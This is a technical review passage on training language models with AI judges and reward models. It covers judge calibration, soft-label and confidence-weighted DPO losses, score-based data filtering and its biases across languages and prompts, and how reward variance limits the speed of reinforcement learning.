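Repeated voting works without access to token probabilities, but it is coarse. If a judge would favor the first response 90% of the time, ten votes will be unanimous in about 35% of cases, and the label becomes a hard 1 with no finite target. Votes also measure how consistent the judge is, so a judge with a steady bias can be wrong in all ten.

Landesberg compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs. The table groups pairs by the probability given to the first response and shows how often that response won according to the reference labels.

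| Range | Stated probability, average | First response won | Token probability, average | First response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap across the five ranges, weighted equally, is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities fell in the two extreme ranges, where the gaps are 0.29 and 0.37, so the error on a typical pair was larger than 0.27. Used as DPO labels, the token probabilities in the top range would set a target margin of about 3.9, while the observed win rate implies a margin of only 0.45. Noise in the reference labels explains some of the gap because it pulls every observed rate toward 50%, but it affects both methods. Landesberg argues that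 token probabilities do worse because the judge has already committed to an answer by the time it writes "A" or "B", whereas asking for a number makes it consider its uncertainty.

Other studies disagree about which source is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites results on both sides and shows that the ranking can change with how the sources are compared, even for the same answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is usually less reliable than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on one source and badly calibrated on the other. Landesberg's result is therefore a reason to test both sources on the judge being used, not a general rule.

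### Correcting position bias and overconfidence

A judge's bias toward one position in the prompt also distorts its probabilities. Suppose the correct probability that the better response wins is 0.70, or 0.85 in log-odds, and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The label becomes 0.86 if the better response comes first and 0.46 if it comes second, which is below 0.5 and so favors the worse response.

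Lee and colleagues run the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities. In the example, the average is 0.66, which restores the right winner but is slightly too low. Averaging the log-odds would give exactly 0.70 if the bias is a constant shift in log-odds. With a very strong bias, the judge gives the first position 0.99 in either order, so the average is 0.5. The label then looks like a tie, although the judge's outputs provide no information about the two responses.

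Averaging over orders doesn't cure general overconfidence. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every label by one number T:

$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A temperature T of about 3.5 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.70. The developer fits T on pairs with known answers. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges and uses human judgments to fit a separate temperature for each judge and criterion. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small fine-tuned judge of correctness whose probabilities were nearly perfectly calibrated after scaling with T = 1.75, which would turn 0.95 into 0.84. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), temperature scaling improved the confidences of eight judges under three wordings of the prompt. The wording had more effect on how often the judges failed to give a confidence, which ranged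 from 1.8% to 10.7% of requests.

Temperature scaling keeps all labels in the same order and on the same side of 0.5, so it can't fix confidences that are in the wrong order. In Landesberg's table, the first response won 57% of the pairs with token probabilities around 0.31 but only 36% of those around 0.69. No single temperature fits the extremes either, since the top range needs a T of nearly 9 and the bottom range a little over 4. A bias toward the first position would produce that asymmetry, though in a sample of 490 pairs it may be chance. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a more basic limit. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, the remaining differences between its confidences are mostly noise, and no temperature can make them informative.

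### Targets and weights

Lee and colleagues used their soft labels to train a reward model, using the loss above with the reward model's margin in place of the policy's. They then used reinforcement learning to train policies against it. For summaries, human raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the preference labels came from people. The experiment shows that AI labels can work. The argument for soft labels was that they carry more information, but the experiment did not compare them with hard AI labels.

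Conservative DPO applies the soft-label loss to the policy itself. The original version gives every pair the same label, such as 0.9, to allow for a general rate of error. Later versions use a separate label for each pair.

Two other methods use confidence to decide how much a pair counts. For both, take the first response to be the one the judge prefers, so that p is at least 0.5. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces each response's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. This simplifies to

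$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply the ordinary hard-label loss by a confidence weight:

$$-(2p-1)\,\log\sigma(m)$$

The table shows the weight each loss puts on a pair labeled 0.70 at the start of training and after the policy's margin has reached 2.

| Loss | Weight on the pair | At m = 0 | At m = 2 | Target margin |
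|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | $1-\sigma(m)$ | 0.50 | 0.12 | None |
| Soft label | $p-\sigma(m)$ | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Geometric average | $(2p-1)\,(1-\sigma((2p-1)m))$ | 0.20 | 0.12 | None |
| Confidence weight | $(2p-1)\,(1-\sigma(m))$ | 0.20 | 0.05 | None |

All three losses that use confidence start out identical, with a weight of p − 0.5, but diverge as the policy learns. Once the margin passes 0.85, the soft label pushes the preferred response back down, while the other two losses keep pushing it up.

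Confidence values need to be accurate when used as soft targets, but when used as weights they mainly need to rank the pairs correctly. Suppose an overconfident judge gives three pairs 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 when they deserve 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. With soft targets, the target margins rise from 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39 to 1.39, 2.20 and 2.94, so training moves every pair toward the wrong margin. With weights, the values rise from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, but training still follows the judge's verdict on every pair, and the most reliable pair still counts most. If all the weights approach 1, training becomes ordinary hard-label DPO. Underconfidence also does little harm to weights, because scaling them all by a common factor acts like changing the learning rate. Soft targets that are too low, however, can make training undo correct preferences.

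A good ordering isn't guaranteed, though. In Landesberg's main experiment, the margin of the judge's top score had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correctness of its choice, so weights based on those margins would be close to random.

### Gains over hard labels

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares three of the losses on the same pairs. The experimenters took token probabilities from the judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, and averaged them over both orders of each pair. They rounded these averages to get the hard labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of keeping the judge's confidence. The table shows how often the trained policy, a much smaller PaLM 2 model, beat PaLM 2-L's responses.

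| Dataset | Hard labels | Soft labels | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans with mostly weaker labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric averaging gained 1.5 to 2.7 points over hard labels. Soft targets did worse than hard labels on five of the six datasets, and the gap was largest where the judge was least confident. Cho and colleagues found a similar weakness in conservative DPO, which beat ordinary DPO in only 3 of 21 combinations of model and test.

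The soft-label policy was the best on average at predicting the judge's preferences, including on pairs from unfamiliar models, so poor learning of the preferences doesn't explain these losses. The paper's explanation is that a policy can match the preference probabilities accurately even when its most likely answer has a low reward, and the test used each policy's most likely answer. The finite targets may also have kept the policy closer to its starting point, which the test didn't count in its favor. A smaller β would raise the log-ratio targets. PaLM 2-L was both the labeler and the evaluator, so the results partly measure agreement with the labeler.

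Kim and colleagues keep the soft target but make it more cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, replaces each label with the least favorable one within a set distance:

$$\hat p = p \pm \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$$

The sign is negative when the policy already favors the first response and positive when it favors the second, and the result stays between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.70 has a target margin of 0.22 instead of 0.85. Any label between about 0.35 and 0.65 has a target of zero, so the method ignores weak preferences. The adjustment shrinks as confidence grows, so a label of 0.95 still has a target of 2.00. At 0 or 1 the adjustment is zero and the loss equals that of ordinary DPO, as Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) show in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, an earlier version of the work. The method therefore offers less protection as a judge becomes more overconfident.

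The experiments fit this account. Kim and colleagues mixed a known share of reversed preferences into the labels of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested three values of ρ.

| Share of reversed preferences | Ordinary DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 40.3–43.2% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 33.3–35.2% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 28.0–29.0% |

The figures are win rates against the dataset's preferred responses. DPO-PRO helped only at 60%, where the mixing leaves every label between 0.4 and 0.6 and favoring the wrong response. With ρ = 0.1, all the targets are then zero, so the gain comes from ignoring misleading labels.

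In a second test, closer to real use, the policy wrote reward functions for a program that allocates health workers' calls to mothers. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of functions ten times to supply the soft label. Without added noise, DPO-PRO scored 1% to 6% higher than ordinary DPO under reward functions designed by people. Its win rate was higher than ordinary DPO's for only two of the four values of ρ.

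Afzali and colleagues tested confidence weights with very weak judges. They trained models of 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of a human preference dataset, then used them to label the other 70% for training policies with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. A trained policy succeeded when a separate reward model scored its response above the starting model's. Averaged over policy sizes, confidence weighting raised the success rate by 3.6 to 5.0 points on dialogue and by 4.7 to 8.2 points on summaries, compared with using a weak model's hard labels. For one of the largest policies, weighting slightly lowered the success rate on dialogue, from 81.4% to 80.6%.

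Better labels probably account for part of this gain. The hard-label baseline follows earlier work by Tao and Li, who train the weak model differently. Afzali and colleagues found that the weak model agreed with human labels on 52% to 57% of pairs with Tao and Li's training and on 63% to 69% with their own.

Two further tests used the new judge throughout. Weighting all the pairs gave an average of 72.3%, against 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30%. Replacing the weight 2p − 1 with p, which discounts doubtful pairs much less, lowered the average from 72.7% to 69.4%. Two other weights that rise with the judge's margin gave 68.4% and 70.1%. A good ordering of the pairs may therefore not be enough, as the shape of the weighting also seems to matter, though each figure comes from a single run.

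### Chance of error and size of preference

A label of 0.70 can reflect either the judge's uncertainty about which answer is better or a weak preference between the two. When one solution to a mathematics problem is right and the other wrong, the judge may be only 70% sure which is which, and checking the solutions would move the label to 0 or 1. When both answers are good and 70 of 100 readers slightly prefer the first, checking the answers would not change that preference.

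The soft-label loss treats a weak preference and a possibly mistaken judge alike, but they call for different training. If the preference is weak, a small target margin is appropriate because moving far from the reference policy gains little. If the judge may be wrong, its errors can cancel over many similar pairs. A hundred doubtful verdicts that all favor careful algebra are strong evidence that it is better, provided the errors are independent. A target of 0.85 on every pair would stop the policy from acting on that evidence, whereas weights let it accumulate. This may be another reason why soft targets did badly in the comparison with geometric averaging.

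The method by Cho and colleagues, PLC-DPO, handles the two cases separately. It uses the policy's own margin, not the judge's confidence, to weight three losses for each pair:

$$q_{\text{clean}}\,[-\log\sigma(m)] + q_{\text{flip}}\,[-\log\sigma(-m)] + q_{\text{tie}}\,\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The weights q sum to one and correspond to keeping the label, reversing it, and treating the pair as a tie. The first two terms together form a soft-label loss that accounts for the chance that the label is wrong. The third term handles pairs with no real preference by pulling the margin toward zero.

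In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with hard-label DPO. It won 51.6% without the option to reverse a label and 57.6% without the option to call a tie. A version that only gave doubtful pairs less weight won 53.4%. The tie option matters more when the data contain many ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, the method's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. However, the policy's margin is a weak guide to which pairs people consider equal. On a separate dataset with several human annotators per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 when the annotators were unanimous and only 0.100 when most called the pair a tie.

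## Filtering training data by score

Preference labels, hard or soft, compare two responses to the same prompt. A filter for supervised fine-tuning instead accepts or rejects individual examples, each a prompt with its response. The policy then learns to imitate every example that passes. It has no rejected responses to learn from, and the examples usually have equal weight, so a bad example that passes counts as much as a good one.

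### Per-prompt and global filters

When rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt, the training set consists of best-of-n winners, so the judge needs to rank responses to the same prompt well, as in best-of-n. This filter keeps a response to every prompt, even if all the responses are bad. A single score threshold for the whole dataset can drop such prompts, but only if a given score indicates the same quality on every prompt.

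A judge can be poor at picking the best response to each prompt but good at picking the best responses from the whole pool. In Landesberg's main experiment, the judge's scores matched the reference scores mostly on which prompts had good answers. If scores and quality are normally distributed, the published correlations imply that keeping the best of four responses to each prompt would raise average quality by roughly 0.1 standard deviations. Keeping the top quarter of all responses, which gives a training set of the same size, would raise it by about 0.6. Even if the judge ordered each prompt's responses at random, keeping the top quarter would still raise it by about 0.5.

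Much of that gain comes from dropping whole prompts. This makes sense when a prompt is too garbled for anyone to answer well. But some prompts get poor answers because they are hard, and those may be the ones the policy most needs to learn from.

### Scores that shift with the prompt

If a judge gives higher scores to some kinds of prompt than to others when response quality is the same, filtering with a single threshold changes the mix of prompts. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave judges the same prompts and responses, professionally translated, in 23 languages. Responses in languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. With the threshold at the median score, the share of responses that passed differed between languages by more than 40 percentage points in the worst case, although pairwise accuracy was often above 90%.

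On safety prompts, one reward model passed 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A dataset with equal numbers of responses in each language would be 74% Ukrainian after filtering. The standard for Ukrainian was also lower. A bad answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and was filtered out, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed. Separate thresholds for each language would help if the developer can tell the languages apart. When the experimenters put Hindi content inside English prompts, a language detector labeled 44% of these prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

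Prompt length has a similar effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* that 17 released judges and reward models all gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, while human ratings showed no clear difference. Score thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. Thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, kept 26% to 35% of the other half. With five of six reward models, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of the responses in its successor, HelpSteer2, though some of this increase may reflect real differences in quality.

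Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether subtracting each prompt's average score does more good than harm. They took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each and kept the 30% of all responses that a reward model scored highest. On the rating scale from 0 to 4, the selections of six reward models averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the order within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The differences between prompts that the subtraction removed were therefore useful on the whole, despite the biases.

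Selecting by the human ratings would have given an average of 3.73. Nearly all of the reward models' shortfall came from how many responses they took from each prompt, which lowered the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Ranking responses incorrectly within prompts lowered it by only 0.04 to 0.06. Since a single person rated each response, part of the larger reduction is noise that no judge could have predicted.

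In the same work, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that a reward model can rank responses more accurately than another but be worse at filtering data. They trained two versions of small reward models on HelpSteer ratings. One learned each prompt's average rating and the differences between its responses, while the other learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version trained only on differences ordered more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the other selected responses rated 0.12 points higher and was the better filter in all five training runs. Accuracy benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 would not show this advantage, although Malik and colleagues list data filtering among the uses of reward models.

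Training on absolute labels is one way to make scores more comparable across prompts. *WildReward* learned from signs of satisfaction in user conversations. On 948 other conversations, it separated satisfied from dissatisfied users much better than reward models trained on preference pairs, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same source and procedure as its training labels. In the HelpSteer test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, its selection averaged 3.24, no better than the others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that preference pairs could also work, because the theory doesn't require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would determine the constants that ordinary Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

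### Precision, recall and yield

Three numbers describe a filter. Precision is the share of kept examples that are good, recall is the share of good examples that the filter keeps, and yield is the share of all examples that it keeps. If a share g of the examples is good, and the judge has a false positive rate of a and a false negative rate of b, then

$$\text{recall} = 1-b, \qquad \text{yield} = g(1-b) + (1-g)\,a, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{g(1-b)}{\text{yield}}$$

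Suppose 60% of 10,000 examples are good, and the judge passes 10% of the bad ones and rejects 30% of the good ones. The filter keeps 4,200 good and 400 bad examples. The yield is 46%, and precision rises from 60% to 91%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table assumes that the scores of good and bad examples follow normal distributions with the same spread, placed so that the middle row matches the example.

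| False positive rate | Recall | Good examples kept | Bad examples kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 2,410 | 80 | 97% |
| 5% | 56% | 3,380 | 200 | 94% |
| 10% | 70% | 4,200 | 400 | 91% |
| 20% | 83% | 5,000 | 800 | 86% |
| 40% | 94% | 5,640 | 1,600 | 78% |

Going from the middle row to the top row removes 320 bad examples but also 1,790 good ones. That may be worthwhile if the developer can cheaply generate more examples, but probably not if the dataset is fixed.

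*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, reports error rates for real judges of mathematics. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM passed 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, while a language model used as a judge passed 33.6% and rejected 16.2%. If 60% of the answers being filtered are correct, these rates give a precision (the share of passed answers that are correct) of 98% for the reward model and 79% for the language model. If only 20% are correct, precision drops to 88% and 38%, so most of the answers in a training set filtered by the language model would be wrong. The two judges were evaluated on different tests, and the incorrect answers given to AceMath-7B-RM had been artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to catch.

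### Good examples missed on hard prompts

The calculation so far assumes that all good examples are equally easy to recognize. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as judges and found that they accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, while their ability to reject incorrect answers showed no clear trend. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. When they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

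Suppose half of the 10,000 examples are easy, with 80% of them good, and half are hard, with 40% good. The table compares two judges that both still pass 10% of bad examples and miss 1,800 good ones. One misses 30% of the good examples in each half, and the other misses 10% of the good easy examples and 70% of the good hard ones.

| | Easy examples kept | Hard examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Misses spread evenly | 2,800 good, 100 bad | 1,400 good, 300 bad |
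| Misses concentrated on hard prompts | 3,600 good, 100 bad | 600 good, 300 bad |

Both filters keep 4,600 examples with a precision of 91%, so the problem is not visible in these figures. Hard prompts made up half of the original data, but they are 37% of the training set in the first case and only 20% in the second, where one in three of the hard examples is bad.

Per-prompt filters can lose hard prompts too. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on training models for physical tasks, discards every prompt whose sampled answers are all wrong, because such tasks are far beyond the model's current ability. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead gives hard mathematics problems more attempts, for example 2, then 10, then 100. If the policy solves a problem on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution rises from 4% with 2 attempts to 87% with 100.

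More attempts help only if the check is very accurate. Among 100 attempts at such a problem, 2 are correct on average. A judge with the error rates of the first example would pass an average of 1.4 correct and 9.8 incorrect solutions, so only about 13% of the solutions it passed would be correct. Mathematics problems with known answers largely avoid this difficulty because the final answer can be checked without a learned judge.

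### Comparisons with random selection

Fine-tuning often helps even without a filter, so a fair test compares a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on a random selection of the same size. Lambert recommends also making the random selection in the same way as the filtered one. A filter that keeps the best response to each prompt should be compared with choosing a random response to each prompt, and a filter that keeps the highest scores overall should be compared with a random draw from the whole pool.

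*ToolRM* (2025) made such a comparison for tool calling, in which a model fills in requests to other software. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 16,000 examples in a dataset, on a random 8,000, and on the 8,000 that its reward model scored highest. The average over six tests was 54.0 before fine-tuning, 61.0 with all the data, 58.4 with the random half and 62.5 with the highest-scoring half. However, the gain over random selection came almost entirely from two tests, both parts of the API-Bank benchmark.

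| | API-Bank 1 | API-Bank 2 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.9 | 66.2 | 47.5 |
| Random half | 49.9 | 54.1 | 61.7 |
| Best-scored half | 63.7 | 66.2 | 61.3 |

On API-Bank, filtering kept fine-tuning from damaging the model's existing abilities but added no new ones. On the other four tests, it did no better than chance.

Other comparisons also favor filtering, though not uniformly. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), 4,000 examples selected by GPT-4o-mini gave a win rate of 42.6%, about the same as a full dataset more than twice the size. A simple filter based on overlapping wording reached 42.4% with 8,000 examples, and random selection did worse than both. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared reward-model filtering with random subsets of equal size for training a judge, and found that filtering helped some datasets much more than others. *Rethinking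 LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) added data in steps of 10%, from the highest scores to the lowest. Performance rose, fell as lower-scoring examples came in, and then recovered as the dataset grew, so the apparent value of a filter can depend on where the developer sets the cutoff.

Difficulty and answer length are strong alternatives to a judge's quality score for selecting training data. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared ways of selecting questions to train a 7B model, keeping the number of training examples at 31,600. The best method for programming was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. For mathematics and science, the best method was to keep the questions that drew the longest answers from a language model. The gains over random selection were about 6 points in programming and 4 in mathematics. A filter that discards good examples on hard prompts would remove the questions that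 these methods keep.

In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers reasoning about images and text, filtering by difficulty or by length instead lowered performance. The paper attributes the drop to less varied answers and keeps all 583,000 examples. The two results may be compatible, because *OpenThoughts* replaced the discarded questions with others, while filtering in *OpenMMReasoner* made the dataset smaller.

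A filter that selects better examples does not always produce a measurably better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train one policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by scores with the prompt averages subtracted. The two training sets shared a little under half of their examples, yet the judges did not prefer either policy over the other. Neither policy clearly beat the model from before DPO, so the test was probably too weak to detect a difference.

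### Repeated rounds of filtering

Many developers filter, retrain, sample from the new policy and filter again. With a per-prompt filter, the effect of selection compounds quickly over these rounds. If the policy learns to imitate the best-of-n responses perfectly, the chance that a new response scores below quantile u of the original policy's scores is $u^n$, and the chance that the best of n new responses does so is $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$. After k rounds with the same judge, the policy therefore behaves like best-of-$n^k$ sampling from the original policy, so three rounds with 8 responses per prompt are equivalent to best-of-512.

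In the earlier example of a judge whose top 1% of answers are all wrong, accuracy would be 81% after the first round, 51% after the second and below 1% after the third. Real policies imitate their training data less exactly, so accuracy would fall more slowly. Still, repeated filtering can expose errors that normally appear only in very large pools, even when each round's pool seems small enough to be safe.

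Repeated filtering can also reduce variety without lowering quality. Suppose a policy writes in two equally good styles, half the time in each, and the judge passes 80% of the answers in one style and 60% in the other. If the policy learns the new proportions exactly, each round multiplies the odds of the favored style by 4/3. Its share grows to 57% after one round, 81% after five and 95% after ten. Precision would stay the same throughout, because every answer is good.

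*EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains a search agent by alternating reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, keeps only one attempt per query and mixes in data from earlier rounds to preserve variety. But among the attempts that pass its reward threshold, it keeps those with the most tool calls, so every round favors the same kind of attempt. Another option is to keep several answers to each prompt. In *OpenThoughts*, using fewer questions with up to 16 answers each worked about as well as more questions with one answer each.

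## Online reinforcement learning: reward variance and the speed of learning

Online reinforcement learning updates the policy after every small batch, whereas repeated filtering retrains it after each large round of samples. It also learns from the responses a filter would discard, by making them less likely. The judge's scores determine the size of every update, so the policy can learn almost nothing from a judge that ranks all the responses correctly if its scores are too close together.

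### The objective and its gradient

Training usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence is again an average of log-ratios, here comparing the policy's current probabilities with those under the reference. For one prompt, the gradient is

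$$\nabla J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\beta(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big], \qquad r_\beta(x,y) = r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The vector ∇log π(y | x) points in the direction that raises the probability of response y fastest. It is multiplied by the advantage, whose sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. The baseline b can be any number that is the same for all responses to the prompt. It doesn't change the average update, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of ∇log π is zero. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the penalty has no effect on the first update.

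In practice, the training program estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. With two responses per prompt, RLOO uses each one's score as the baseline for the other. Leaving out the penalty, the update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

DPO's gradient has the same bracket, but every pair starts with the same weight, whatever the judge's margin, whereas RLOO uses the margin as the weight. A pair with a margin of 3 moves the policy a hundred times as far as a pair with a margin of 0.03, and a tie doesn't move it at all. The average squared margin between two sampled responses is twice the reward variance, so the variance sets the typical size of these weights.

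### Why nearly equal scores give a nearly zero gradient

If all responses had the same score, every advantage would be zero. Nearly equal scores limit the size of the gradient. If G is the maximum length of ∇log π, the gradient's length is at most G times the average absolute advantage, and therefore at most G times the standard deviation of the advantages. This bound doesn't depend on how the responses are ranked, so even a perfect ranking can't make up for small margins.

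*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved a bound of this kind for language models and extended it to PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. This bound falls with the cube root of the variance rather than the square root, as the one above does, but it has the same consequence.

They also tested whether the small gradient itself slows learning, since reinforcement learning can also fail because the policy never samples a good response. To rule this out, they used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. On examples where nearly all the likely answers had the same low reward, reinforcement learning still made hardly any progress in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training on the correct answers quickly reached the maximum reward on the same examples.

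### Three theorems about speed

Razin and colleagues turn the small gradient into a statement about training time. Their first theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise an average reward by a chosen amount γ:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is calculated from the judge's scores under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. C depends on γ, the penalty strength, the maximum response length and how strongly the policy's parameters affect its outputs. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to gains in true quality as well as in the judge's score. The proof shows that the variance can only grow slowly when it starts low. This step is needed because a gradient that is small at the start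 could still grow quickly once training begins.

The theorem gives a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, complements this by showing that, with the simplest policy gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the score used for training, and true quality may not improve with it.

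The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true quality, and a very inaccurate one with which it takes much less time. The accurate model in the proof ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a score of 1 and all the others scores close to zero, in the wrong order. With a million possible responses, it would order at most two pairs in a million correctly. Training is still fast because the policy only has to learn to write the one good response. The time this takes is at most proportional to one over that response's starting probability, so the advantage is of little practical use if the starting policy almost never writes it.

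The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, including equal ones, so at nearly every level some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning. The theorem therefore doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

The third theorem shows that the better reward model depends on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Suppose responses A and B are both good. Judge 1 gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, while judge 2 gives 1 to B and −1 to everything else. A policy that writes A half the time and B once in 10,000 attempts has a reward variance of 1 under judge 1 and 0.0004 under judge 2, so it learns quickly from judge 1 and slowly from judge 2. The reverse is true for a policy that writes B half the time and A once in 10,000 attempts, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

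All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates gradients from a few samples per prompt. The second and third also assume a tabular policy, like the one in the four-answer example, with separate logits for each prompt. Unlike a neural network, such a policy can't transfer what it learns from one prompt to another. For tabular policies, the proof gives a stronger lower bound on time, with an exponent of −1/2 instead of −1/3, so making every margin ten times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer.

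### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues also tested the theory on real language models. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgment because they needed a measure of true quality that they could apply to every response. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model that they had first fine-tuned on ordinary instructions.

One experiment used five reward models trained on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM. The share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself ranged from 100% to 0% across the five models. For the other prompts, the pairs were other models' responses, taken from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's own scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserved ArmoRM's ranking of responses but nearly removed the differences between their scores on those prompts.

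To put the reward models' scores on a common scale before training, the experimenters sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 responses. The table shows pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses (on-policy) and on the responses in UltraFeedback (off-policy).

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
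|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Since the total variance of each model's scores is 1 on this scale, each variance in the table is also the share of the total that lies within prompts. ArmoRM's share, 26%, happens to match that of the judge in Landesberg's main experiment. The scaling also gives differences between prompts an indirect effect. If a reward model scores some prompts much higher than others, its total spread is large, and dividing by that spread shrinks the margins between responses to the same prompt.

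The experimenters then trained the policy against each reward model for six epochs with RLOO, using two responses per prompt, and repeated each run three times. Training on the compressed model raised true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

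The next table shows how well each property predicted the gains after one epoch, as correlations over the six reward models.

| Property | Gain in the judge's own score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

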